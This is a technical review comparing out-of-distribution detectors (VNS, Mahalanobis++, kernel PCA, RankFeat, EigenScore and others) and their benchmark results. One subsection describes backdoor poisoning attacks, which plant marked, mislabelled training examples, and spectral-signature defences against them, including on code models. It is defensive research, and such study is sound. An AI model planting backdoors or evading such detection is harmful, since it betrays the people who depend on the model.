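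In *AD-DMKDE*, Bustos-Brinez, Gallego-Mejia and González (2022) turn this estimate into an anomaly detector. They train the frequencies and offsets so that the inner products match the Gaussian kernel more closely. They then compute the density of each item in a validation set and choose the threshold so that the share of items below it equals the known anomaly rate, though in practice this rate is often unknown. They compared the detector with 11 other methods on 20 small datasets, and it had the best or joint-best F1 score on 11 of the datasets. The next-best method, which combines a neural network with an ordinary kernel density estimate, was best or joint best on eight.

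A later version, *LEAN-DMKDE* (Gallego-Mejia, Bustos-Brinez and González, 2022), comes even closer to VNS. It trains a network to compress the data and keeps only the $r$ largest eigenvalues of the density matrix, so the density estimate is proportional to $\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i\alpha_i$. With $r = 1$ this is $\lambda\alpha$, the same quantity that determines the rank-one gain in VNS. The main remaining differences are the Fourier features and the training, which adjusts the directions and eigenvalues to maximise the likelihood of the data.

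### A Watson distribution for each class

The rank-one gain also corresponds to a parametric density. The Watson distribution describes unit vectors that cluster around an axis, with $h$ and $-h$ equally likely. *Statistical Estimation and Clustering of Group-invariant Orientation Parameters* (2015) gives its density as

$$f(h) = \frac{e^{\kappa(u^\top h)^2}}{Z(\kappa)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the concentration and $Z(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. The log-density is $\kappa\alpha - \log Z(\kappa)$, a linear function of the alignment $\alpha$ plus a constant. For large classes, the rank-one gain is close to $2 - 2\alpha/\lambda$, which has the same form with the opposite sign. Any Watson distribution around $u$ with positive $\kappa$ therefore ranks inputs exactly as the gain does.

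*The Multivariate Watson Distribution* (2011) shows that for positive $\kappa$, the maximum-likelihood axis of a Watson distribution is the top eigenvector of the data's second-moment matrix. VNS uses the same axis, although it was chosen for a different reason.

The two approaches differ in how strongly each class responds to alignment. The slope of the gain is $2/\lambda$, as if every class had $\kappa = 2/\lambda$, so the implied concentration falls as the class becomes tighter. The fitted $\kappa$ rises instead, because it must make the expected alignment under the model equal to $\lambda$. *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* (2016) gives upper and lower bounds for the solution. On the ordinary sphere in three dimensions, *False discovery rate analysis of brain diffusion direction maps* (2008) finds that $1-\lambda$ is close to $1/\kappa$ for concentrated data. With $D$ features,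 where $D$ is large, the solution is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \frac{D-1}{2(1-\lambda)}.$$

The table compares the two for $D = 2048$.

| Top eigenvalue λ | Concentration implied by VNS | Fitted Watson concentration | Rise in gain if α falls by 0.1 | Fall in log-density if α falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5.7 | about 1,600 | 0.57 | about 160 |
| 0.70 | 2.9 | about 3,400 | 0.29 | about 340 |

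Scaling every class by the same factor would not change the ranking, but VNS reverses the order of the class weights. In a tight class, the members' alignments vary little, so a fall of 0.1 is strong evidence of novelty, yet VNS gives it half as much weight as the same fall in the loose class. This helps in practice because the gain for zero alignment is about 2 in every class, so no class can dominate the weighted sum. A sum of fitted log-densities would depend mostly on the tightest classes. The fitted values are also too high for real features, because the Watson distribution assumes that vectors spread evenly around the axis.

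VNS can therefore be computed without a density model, as claimed. It doesn't require choosing a family of distributions, solving for $\kappa$, computing $Z(\kappa)$ or inverting a covariance matrix. The full score, with its probability weights, also isn't the logarithm of a normalised density. But the claim is misleading, because a class gain contains no evidence of novelty that a simple density estimate lacks.

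### Likelihoods and background models

A likelihood detector fits a probability model to the known data and flags inputs with low density under that model. This can fail with deep generative models, which sometimes assign a higher likelihood to images from another source than to images like their training data.

A Gaussian distribution shows how a novel input can have a high likelihood. With 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of a random vector is almost always between 850 and 1,150. The density is highest at the vector of all zeros, where the log-density is about 500 higher than at a typical vector. But samples almost never fall near it, because the region around it has so little volume. Similarly, an unusually plain image can have a higher likelihood than any real photograph and still be novel.

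A likelihood ratio corrects for this by subtracting the log-likelihood under a second, background model:

$$\log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x).$$

If an image gets a high likelihood merely because it is simple, the background model should also give it a high likelihood. The two largely cancel, leaving the evidence specific to the known data.

Pasarkar and Dieng base the whole-dataset term of VNS on this idea, which they credit to work by Ren and colleagues from 2019 and 2021. They even describe the term as modelling "a background density", which fits poorly with their claim that no density model is needed. When VNS uses one class and the prediction is confident, the score with $g = 1$ is approximately

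$$1 - \Big(\frac{2\alpha_c}{\lambda_c} - \frac{\alpha_{\text{all}}}{\lambda_{\text{all}}}\Big).$$

Apart from a constant, the bracket is the log-ratio of two Watson densities, one for the class and one for the whole training set.

The subtraction can also remove evidence of novelty. An input at a right angle to both leading directions has a class gain of 2 and a whole-dataset gain of 1, so its score is 1. An input with half the usual alignment with its class but ordinary alignment with the whole dataset has gains of 1 and 0, so it also scores 1. The correction therefore suits near-OOD inputs, which share the general features of the known data, better than completely unfamiliar ones.

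In Pasarkar and Dieng's tests, the background term made almost no difference on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but raised the average AUROC on Swin-T from 86.7% to 88.8%. The probability weights probably explain the difference. Judging by the matching results in their table, the search gave an exponent of $\gamma = 0.1$ for the first two networks and $0.5$ for Swin-T. A larger exponent reduces the sum of these weights, so the background term counts for more.

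### The Mahalanobis distance and its Gaussian assumptions

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input is from the nearest class mean:

$$d_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c), \qquad \text{score} = \min_c d_c(h).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the average covariance of the features around their own class means. The formula resembles leverage with the class mean subtracted. It also gives a likelihood, because the log-density of a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$ is $-\frac12 d_c(h)$ plus a constant. The constant is the same for every class because they share $\Sigma$, so the nearest class is the one with the highest density.

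The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts $d_{\text{all}}(h)$, the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, from the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein explain that it was intended as a likelihood ratio for near-OOD inputs. VNS with the whole-dataset term has the same structure but uses Watson distributions instead of Gaussians.

Both versions assume that the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Müller and Hein tested these assumptions because the detector's accuracy varied strangely between networks. With a SwinV2 transformer that classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, the detector accepted 58.2% of the images in NINCO, an OOD test set, as in-distribution. With a less accurate ViT (84.5%), it accepted only 31.3%.

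Feature length explained much of the difference. Müller and Hein prove that if features follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared length concentrates around $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2 had nearly constant lengths, but the lengths of the network's actual features varied far more. Their distribution also had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Müller and Hein tested the second assumption by measuring how much each class's variance deviated from the shared variance. The deviation score was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for the ViT.

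These violations make the distance depend on the feature vector's length. A short vector lies relatively close to the classes with short means, and the classes with widely scattered features inflate the shared covariance, which makes the distance even smaller. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the feature vectors of novel images and got worse when they shortened them.

Their fix, Mahalanobis++, first scales all feature vectors to length 1. For SwinV2, this lowered the deviation score to 0.12 and the share of NINCO images that the detector accepted to 31.3%. The wrongly rejected known images came from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634, which suggests that the shared covariance fitted the classes more evenly.

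Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet models on five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 before and after scaling, in percent.

| Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5 | 44.5 | 90.2 | 63.7 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 |
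| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k with "augreg" | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| Average of all 44 models | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |

Scaling improved the ordinary distance in 41 of the 44 models and the relative distance in 39. Mahalanobis++, the scaled ordinary distance, was the best detector tested in 30 models. Two of the three models in which scaling did not improve the ordinary distance were ViTs trained with augreg, a combination of data augmentation and regularisation, and their feature lengths already behaved as expected under a Gaussian. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50. Scaling made the relative version worse on all three ordinary ResNets, by more than 10 percentage points on two of them. This matters for the VNS comparisons because Pasarkar and Dieng use the relative version as their baseline.

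The fix also removed failures on images that any detector should flag. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of simple synthetic image and counted a failure when the detector accepted at least 10% of the images of one kind. The original distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests on three networks, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

These results support Pasarkar and Dieng's concern about distributional assumptions, since the detector failed where its assumptions were badly wrong. But much of the improvement came from scaling the features, which VNS also does. On unit-length features, the Gaussian and Watson log-densities are both quadratic functions of $h$ and differ mainly in which directions they emphasise. When Pasarkar and Dieng replaced the gains in VNS with Mahalanobis distances on scaled features, keeping the probability weights, the average AUROC changed by between −1.9 and +0.9 points,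 depending on the network and dataset.

### Nearest neighbours and reconstruction errors

The nearest-neighbour detector stores all the reference features, scaled to length 1, and uses the distance to the $k$-th closest as its score. Since

$$\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,h_i^\top h,$$

this ranks inputs by the $k$-th largest cosine with the reference items. The exact order-2 gain uses the average of the squares of these cosines. The two detectors therefore summarise the same list of numbers in different ways.

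The difference matters for rare but legitimate inputs. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 reference items lie along one axis, the other 10 lie along a perpendicular axis, and a new input matches those 10 exactly. With $k = 5$, its nearest-neighbour distance is zero. Its order-2 gain is about 1.98 out of a maximum of 2, because its average squared cosine with the reference items is only 0.01. A density estimate with a narrow kernel would also show a separate peak at the second axis, so the gain is misleadingly high because its kernel is wide.

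Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) replaces the stored items with a subspace. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, transform the features with a map $\Phi$, find the $q$ directions in which the transformed training data vary most, and score each input by the part that these directions can't reproduce:

$$e(h) = \big\lVert (I - U_qU_q^\top)(\Phi(h)-\mu_\Phi)\big\rVert.$$

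The columns of $U_q$ are the $q$ directions, and $\mu_\Phi$ is the mean of the transformed data. In the simpler version, $\Phi$ only scales the features to length 1. The other version then adds random Fourier features, which lowered the average FPR95 from 58.4% to 48.6% on a ResNet-50. Pasarkar and Dieng tested this detector with its recommended settings, without tuning, on a partly different set of tests and found much weaker results.

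Pasarkar and Dieng name two differences between kernel PCA and VNS. Kernel PCA uses one matrix for the whole dataset, while VNS has one for each class. They also say that kernel PCA measures reconstruction error, while VNS measures a change in diversity. The second difference disappears in the rank-one version. For a unit vector $h$, without subtracting the mean, the squared reconstruction error from the single direction $u$ is

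$$\lVert h - u\,u^\top h\rVert^2 = 1-\alpha.$$

Within one class, ranking by the order-infinity gain $1 - \alpha/\lambda$ gives the same order as ranking by reconstruction error, so VNS could equally be described as a probability-weighted sum of rescaled reconstruction errors, one for each likely class.

### Letting the test input change the covariance

VNS adds $hh^\top$ to the reference matrix and measures the change. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, subtract a similar term and then measure a distance with the altered matrix. They are concerned that outliers in the training data can inflate the covariance in some directions, which makes the Mahalanobis distance insensitive to novel inputs that deviate in those directions.

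They first scale the features to length 1. Let $h_r$ be the part of the input that lies in the residual space, the span of the training directions with the smallest eigenvalues. The score is

$$\min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top\big(\Sigma - h_rh_r^\top\big)^{-1}(h-\mu_c)}.$$

The method leaves the main directions unchanged because they describe what the known classes share. Reducing the covariance along $h_r$ is supposed to make the distance more sensitive in that direction.

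The Sherman-Morrison formula shows that it usually does the opposite. With $p = h_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}h_r$, the squared distance becomes

$$d_c(h) + \frac{\big((h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h_r\big)^2}{1-p}.$$

The second term is positive only if $p < 1$. Guo and colleagues report that $p$ is well above 1 in their ImageNet experiments, so the correction makes the distance smaller. When $p$ is very large, the correction removes almost all of the deviation along the input's own residual direction. The method may therefore work because it discards noisy variation, which would be consistent with their finding that the corrected scores vary less.

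Compared with a Mahalanobis distance on scaled features, the full method lowered the average FPR95 from 60.4% to 51.8% on ResNet-50 and from 33.2% to 26.9% on a ViT. On its own, the dynamic step raised the ResNet-50 figure to 61.8% and lowered the ViT figure to 32.3%. Most of the improvement on the ViT appeared when the method also switched to the within-class covariance, which Mahalanobis++ already uses. That switch was not tested without the dynamic step, so it is hard to say how much the dynamic step contributed.

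### Storage, assumptions and cost

In the table, $C$ is the number of classes, $D$ the number of features, $N$ the total number of reference items, $F$ the number of Fourier features and $q$ the number of principal directions. The last column gives the approximate order of the computation per input after the network has produced the features.

| Method | What it stores | What it assumes | Work per input |
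|---|---|---|---|
| VNS, rank-one | One direction and eigenvalue per class | Each class has one dominant direction | CD |
| Exact order-2 gains | One D × D matrix per class | A very wide kernel is good enough | CD² |
| Density matrix with Fourier features | One F × F matrix and the frequencies | A Gaussian kernel of suitable width | FD + F² |
| Mahalanobis++ | Class means and one D × D matrix | Gaussian classes with equal covariance | D² + CD |
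| Relative Mahalanobis++ | The same, plus an overall mean and matrix | A Gaussian background as well | D² + CD |
| Nearest neighbours | All N feature vectors | Known inputs have close neighbours | ND |
| Kernel PCA with Fourier features | q directions, a mean and the frequencies | Known data lie near a subspace after the transformation | FD + Fq |
| Dynamic covariance calibration | As Mahalanobis++, plus the residual directions | Residual directions need correcting for each input | D² + CD |

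Nearest neighbours is the only method here whose storage grows with the number of reference items. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Fang and colleagues found that it needed about 20 gibibytes of storage and 15.6 milliseconds per image for the search, while kernel PCA with Fourier features needed 29 mebibytes and 0.09 milliseconds.

Measured times can also depend more on the software than on the method. Pasarkar and Dieng report 64.7 milliseconds per image for relative Mahalanobis++ on ResNet-50 and 0.78 for VNS. Both times include running the network. An efficient version of the relative distance adds only a fraction of a percent to the network's multiplications, so most of the eighty-fold difference probably comes from a slow implementation of that distance.

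## Why do some detectors treat a large top eigenvalue as a sign of novelty?

An input is novel under the gain $1 - \alpha/\lambda$ when it aligns weakly with the leading direction of the known data. Several other detectors instead treat a large top eigenvalue, or strong alignment with a top eigenvector, as a sign of novelty. The two rules don't conflict, because they apply to different matrices. VNS decomposes a matrix of many known inputs, which Pasarkar and Dieng assume to be clean. The other detectors decompose either a matrix that describes a single new input or a matrix of a dataset that already contains the outliers.

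### The feature map of one image

A convolutional network computes a feature vector $h$ for each position in a coarse grid over the image and averages these vectors only near the end. *RankFeat* (Song, Sebe and Wang, 2022) puts the vectors of one image in a matrix $X$, with one column for each of the $P$ positions. The squares of its singular values $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, which is the sum of $hh^\top$ over the positions. So $s_1^2/P$ is the top eigenvalue of an uncentred second-moment matrix, but the vectors all come from one image and keep their original lengths.

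Song and colleagues found that, in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, $s_1$ tended to be much larger for OOD images than for ID images, while the other singular values were about the same. A large $s_1$ means that the vectors at different positions are long, point in similar directions, or both.

Such an image can still align weakly with the known data. Suppose image A has the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ at its four positions, and image B has $(1,0)$ at all four. The singular values are 1.72 and 1.02 for A, and 2 and 0 for B. Let the reference set be the four-vector set from the first section. The average vector of A lies along the reference set's top eigenvector, so A has a gain of $-0.35$. The average vector of B has alignment 0.5 and a gain of $+0.32$. B therefore counts as novel under both rules, because its positions all share one direction and that direction differs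 from the main direction of the known data.

RankFeat doesn't use $s_1$ as a score. It removes the first component and scores what is left:

1. Find $s_1$ and its singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ for the feature map from one of the last two blocks of the network.
2. Subtract the first component, which gives $X' = X - s_1u_1v_1^\top$.
3. Pass $X'$ through the remaining layers to get new logits.
4. Exponentiate the logits, add them up and take the logarithm. A low result marks the image as novel.

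Subtracting the first component usually removes much of the average feature vector, for the same reason that the top eigenvector of a class is close to its mean. Song and colleagues nevertheless found that the predicted class stayed the same for most ID images and changed for most OOD images.

To explain this, they derive an upper bound on the score:

$$\text{score} < \frac1P\Big(\sum_i s_i - s_1\Big)\lVert W\rVert_\infty + \lVert b\rVert_\infty + \log Q,$$

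where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the last layer and $Q$ is the number of classes. They point out that subtracting a larger $s_1$ lowers the bound more. This is true, but it doesn't explain the detection. The detector ranks images by the score that remains, and the remaining bound contains only the other singular values, which are similar for ID and OOD images. The bound shows at most why novel images lose an unfair advantage, not why they end up with lower scores than known ones.

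They also made a more helpful measurement, comparing the eigenvalues of the feature maps with those expected from a matrix of random numbers. For maps from the last block, removing the first component reduced the divergence between the two from 18.24 to 15.79 for OOD images, but only from 18.36 to 17.07 for ID images. Without that component, the OOD maps therefore look more like noise than the ID maps do, which plausibly leads to weaker logits.

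### RankFeat's results, then and later

Song and colleagues tested RankFeat on a ResNetv2-101 with four OOD datasets: one of plant and animal photographs, two of scenes, and one of textures. The table gives averages in percent. GradNorm, which measures the size of the network's gradients, had the lowest FPR95 among the earlier detectors.

| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First component removed, last two blocks combined | 36.80 | 92.15 |
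| First component removed, last block only | 39.69 | 87.84 |
| First two components removed, last block only | 57.92 | 87.51 |
| First three components removed, last block only | 61.94 | 86.17 |
| Only the first component kept, last block only | 58.49 | 86.30 |
| GradNorm | 54.70 | 86.71 |

The combined version greatly improved the FPR95, lowering it by 17.9 percentage points. The evidence that the first component causes the problem is weaker, because keeping only that component gives nearly the same AUROC as removing it from the same block, and about the same as GradNorm. The versions differ mainly in FPR95.

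The result also held on two other networks, though the margin was smaller on a transformer, where the FPR95 was 51.58%, compared with 57.59% for the next-best method. The method takes little compute because it needs only one singular value. Power iteration estimates this value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix until the vector settles on the top direction. With 20 steps, scoring took about 9 milliseconds per image, compared with 18 for a full decomposition.

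RankFeat did much worse in a later comparison on smaller ResNet-18 networks. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025), which is about the rank order of classes and not matrix rank, lists RankFeat's results next to those of more than 30 other detectors. For CIFAR-100, RankFeat's AUROC was 61.88% on near-OOD images and 67.10% on far-OOD images, while plain softmax confidence reached 80.27% and 77.76%. RankFeat's FPR95 was 80.59% and 69.45%, compared with 54.80% and 58.70% for softmax confidence.

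For ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, RankFeat's AUROC on far-OOD images was 38.22%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The score tended to rank novel images as more familiar than known ones, and a larger test set wouldn't fix that. The link between a dominant first component and novelty seems to depend on the network.

*RankFeat&RankWeight* (Song, Wang and Sebe, 2023), a journal extension, also removes the top component from a weight matrix in one of the last layers. Combining both removals lowered the average FPR95 on the original ImageNet benchmark to 16.13%. But a weight matrix is the same for every input, so its top singular value can't indicate whether a particular image is novel. Removing the top component from the weights is better understood as a change to the classifier.

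### The spread of a diffusion model's guesses

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. If we add noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to an image $x$, many clean images could have produced the noisy result $x_t$. An ideal denoiser $D(x_t)$ returns their average, weighted by how probable each one is given $x_t$. The posterior covariance describes how far these images spread around that average, and its top eigenvalue is large when they vary greatly in at least one direction. In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect this spread to be larger when $x$ comes from a source the model never saw, so they treat a large top eigenvalue as a sign of novelty.

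Their method rests on an identity for an ideal denoiser:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma_t^2\,\nabla D(x_t).$$

The matrix $\nabla D$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the noisy image. It is too large to compute in full, so Shoushtari and colleagues nudge the noisy image slightly along a direction $v$ and observe the change:

$$\nabla D(x_t)\,v \approx \frac{D(x_t + cv) - D(x_t - cv)}{2c}.$$

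They use the result as the next direction and repeat, keeping the directions perpendicular to each other. After a few rounds, the directions converge to the top eigenvectors, and the size of the response gives the eigenvalues. To compute the score, they add up the three largest eigenvalues, combine them over 20 random draws of the noise, standardise the result against training images, and sum over several noise levels. With five noise levels, each round takes 600 runs of the denoiser per image, while VNS needs one run of a classifier.

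The theoretical argument has a gap. Shoushtari and colleagues show that a denoiser trained on known data makes larger errors on novel data than a denoiser trained on the novel data would. But detection depends on how a single denoiser's errors on novel data compare with its errors on known data, and simple novel images might be easier to denoise than complicated known ones. Also, the average squared error equals the total posterior variance only for inputs from the training distribution. On other inputs, the model's estimated variance can be small even when its error is large.

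Suppose, in a one-dimensional example, that the known data consist of the values $-1$ and $1$, equally common, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The posterior variance at a noisy value $y$ is $1 - \tanh^2(y)$. It is 1 at $y = 0$, so an input halfway between the known values stands out. The variance falls to 0.42 at $y = 1$ and 0.01 at $y = 3$. It is low at $y = 3$, far beyond the known data, because 1 is much more likely than $-1$ to have produced that input.

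As the noise grows, the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the training data, because when noise hides the image completely, the possible clean images follow the training distribution. Shoushtari and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that all eigenvalues approach $\sigma_t^2$ in this limit. Either way, the eigenvalues no longer depend on the input, which fits their finding that detection gets worse at high noise levels.

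The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the theory. Over 12 pairs of known and novel datasets, the score had an average AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 81.7% for DDPM-OOD, which measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs an image. The most impressive result was on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the score reached 88.4% and no other method in the main comparison exceeded 61.8%.

Part of the average advantage comes from tuning. Shoushtari and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but they chose the noise levels and how to combine the random draws separately for each pair of datasets, using 500 known and 500 novel images. With the same settings for all pairs, the average AUROC was 83.4%, or 84.0% with only the largest eigenvalue. The CIFAR-10 result hardly changed, at 86.9%. But for CIFAR-100 against photographs of faces, the AUROC fell from 70.0% to 44.8%, which means the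 faces tended to have smaller eigenvalues than the CIFAR-100 images. The abstract of *EigenScore* as published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 reports an improvement of up to 2% over the best baseline, down from up to 5% in the 2025 preprint.

### The volume of several answers

Language-model researchers build a similar matrix from several answers to one question. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sample $K$ answers and take a vector describing each from a middle layer of the model. They then compute

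$$\frac1K\log\det(G + \delta I),$$

where $G$ contains the inner products of the answer vectors, after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries, and $\delta$ is a small ridge. This score is also called EigenScore, although it has nothing to do with diffusion models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, use the determinant of a similar matrix and apply it to reworded questions as well as to answers.

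A large volume means that the answers disagree, which suggests that the model is unsure and may be making things up. A large top eigenvalue is reassuring here because, as in the Vendi Score, the top eigenvalue is largest when vectors of a fixed length are identical.

### Poisoned examples in a training set

In a backdoor attack, someone adds training images with a small mark and a false label. The network learns to associate the mark with that label. It classifies ordinary images correctly, but it misclassifies any image to which the attacker adds the mark. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the poisoned images after training the network once. For each label, they subtract the mean feature vector $\mu$, find the top eigenvector $v$ of the covariance matrix, and score every image by

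$$\big((h_i - \mu)^\top v\big)^2.$$

Strong alignment with the top direction is a warning sign here because the matrix is centred and the outliers helped to create that direction. The images with the highest scores are removed, and the model is trained again from scratch.

The earlier set of nine identical vectors $(1,0)$ and one odd vector $(0,1)$ illustrates both rules. Its top eigenvector is $(1,0)$ without centring and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with centring.

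| Item | Squared component along the top eigenvector, uncentred | The same, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 1 | 0.02 |
| The odd one | 0 | 1.62 |

Both matrices single out the same vector, one by its weak alignment and the other by its strong alignment.

The step from this example to real data requires the poisoned group to be far enough from the clean one. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images with one label is poisoned, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the means of the clean and poisoned groups. The covariance of the mixture is

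$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The last term adds variance only along $\Delta$. If it is large enough, it pulls the top eigenvector towards $\Delta$. Tran and colleagues prove that this works when neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

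There is then a threshold such that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean images fall above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images fall below it. The means must be about 11 standard deviations apart for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and about 24 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Rarer outliers must be more extreme to affect the top eigenvector.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the features in Tran and colleagues' experiments don't appear to meet it. In one experiment, adding 500 poisoned images (marked airplanes) to 5,000 clean bird images moved the mean feature vector by 6.2, so the means of the two groups are about 68 apart. Judging by the singular values they report, this is at most half the distance the condition requires. They still found a clear separation between the two groups' scores.

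The same experiment shows why centring is essential. The mean vector had a length of about 79, so without centring it would add about 6,200 to the energy along its direction. This is several times the variance along any direction, so the top eigenvector would point mostly along the mean.

The main results cover 16 attacks on CIFAR-10. Before the removal, the networks assigned the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images. Afterwards, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 attacks. It left the most, 57 out of 250, in the attack that had initially worked least well. A network that has barely learned the mark would be expected to separate the marked images less. The method failed when applied directly to pixels.

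The method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and it removes 1.5 times that number from every label. On a clean label, strong alignment with the top eigenvector only means that an image differs from the average in a common way, so the method discards legitimate images. This loss tends not to be visible in the results, because accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 92% to 93%.

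Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models that process computer code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They varied the number of eigenvectors from 1 to 50, the share of data removed, and the model that supplied the features. The usual settings were not the best in two-thirds of the attack scenarios, and no single configuration was best in all of them. In one scenario, better settings cut the attack's success rate after the defence from 100% to 4.29%. The share of poisoned examples removed also poorly predicted whether the attack still worked after retraining.

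### Outliers in several directions

If a dataset contains several kinds of outlier, the top eigenvector may point towards only one of them. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, spread the weight over all directions with large eigenvalues. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the contaminated data, their score is

$$\tau_i = (x_i-\mu)^\top U (x_i-\mu), \qquad U = \frac{\exp(\beta\Sigma)}{\mathrm{Tr}\exp(\beta\Sigma)}.$$

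The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ with $e^{\beta\lambda_j}$. Dividing by the trace makes the new eigenvalues add up to 1, so $U$ is a density matrix. It is the density matrix that maximises $\beta\,\mathrm{Tr}(U\Sigma)$ plus the entropy of its eigenvalues. The first term is larger when $U$ puts more weight on directions with high variance, and the entropy is larger when the weight is spread over many directions.

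At $\beta = 0$, all directions have equal weight, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by the number of features. As $\beta$ grows, the score approaches that of spectral signatures. In their outlier detector, Dong and colleagues divide $\Sigma$ by its largest eigenvalue first and recommend $\beta = 4$.

In an example dataset with 128 features, 80% of the items have mean 0 and variance 1 in every feature. Another 10% lie on the first axis at a distance of 9.6 from the centre, half on each side, and the last 10% lie on the second axis at a distance of 9.06. The two largest eigenvalues are then about 10 and 9, and the other 126 are about 0.8.

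| Score | Ordinary items, on average | Outliers on the first axis | Outliers on the second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance / 128 (β = 0) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Quantum entropy score (β = 4) | 1 | 19 | 11 |
| Top eigenvector only | 1 | 92 | 0 |

The plain distance misses both groups because ordinary items' small deviations add up across all 128 directions. The top eigenvector misses the second group entirely, but the quantum entropy score finds both.

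Dong and colleagues tested the score on synthetic data, on word vectors from a novel mixed with vectors from Wikipedia articles, and on CIFAR-10 images with altered pixels. On all three, it had a higher AUROC than either extreme for a wide range of $\beta$. The idea also speeds up methods that estimate a mean by repeatedly removing outliers. A method that uses one direction at a time may need as many rounds as there are features, whereas the number of rounds in the entropy version grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of features.

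The score works best when ordinary data vary about equally in all directions. Otherwise, it gives the most weight to directions with large eigenvalues that come from the ordinary data themselves. For the two real datasets, Dong and colleagues therefore rescaled the data using the covariance of a separate clean sample. Someone cleaning an unknown dataset may struggle to get such a sample, but an OOD detector already has one in its reference set. After the rescaling, the score at $\beta = 0$ is a Mahalanobis distance, up to a constant factor.

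There must also be enough outliers to produce a large eigenvalue together. One item at a distance of 9.6 among 1,000 ordinary ones would raise the variance in its direction by only about 0.09. The method therefore suits batches that contain many novel inputs, but it can't replace a detector that scores inputs one at a time.

### What a large value means for each matrix

| Method | Matrix | Centred? | Data in the matrix | Meaning of a large value |
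|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNS | Second moments of a class's features | No | Many known inputs, assumed clean | Strong alignment with the top eigenvector: familiar |
| RankFeat | Feature map of one image | No | The new image alone | Large first singular value: novel on the original network, but not reliably on others |
| EigenScore for diffusion models | Posterior covariance | Yes, around the average guess | Possible clean versions of the new image | Large top eigenvalues: the model is unsure, so probably novel |
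| EigenScore for language models | Inner products of answer vectors | Not around the average answer | Several answers to one question | Large determinant: the answers disagree |
| Spectral signatures | Covariance of the features with one label | Yes | Possibly contaminated | Strong alignment with the top eigenvector: possibly poisoned |
| Quantum entropy scoring | Covariance of the dataset, rescaled if necessary | Yes | Contaminated | Large components along high-variance directions: probably an outlier |

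## What do the benchmark comparisons show?

VNS has the highest average AUROC on all three image datasets Pasarkar and Dieng tested it on. Its lead is less than one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The lead is larger on ImageNet-1K, but most of it comes from one network, and it nearly disappears when the strongest competing method uses the same probability weights.

### Datasets, networks and rivals

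The tests follow the OpenOOD benchmark, including its near-OOD and far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, which include the MNIST handwritten digits. The CIFAR-100 tests use the same sets, with CIFAR-10 replacing CIFAR-100 as an OOD set. Each CIFAR result is an average over three ResNet-18 networks. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD sets are SSB-Hard and NINCO, the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the networks are ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The near-OOD sets are harder than the far-OOD sets, as Pasarkar and Dieng's own results confirm, although they call the near-OOD sets easy and the far-OOD sets hard.

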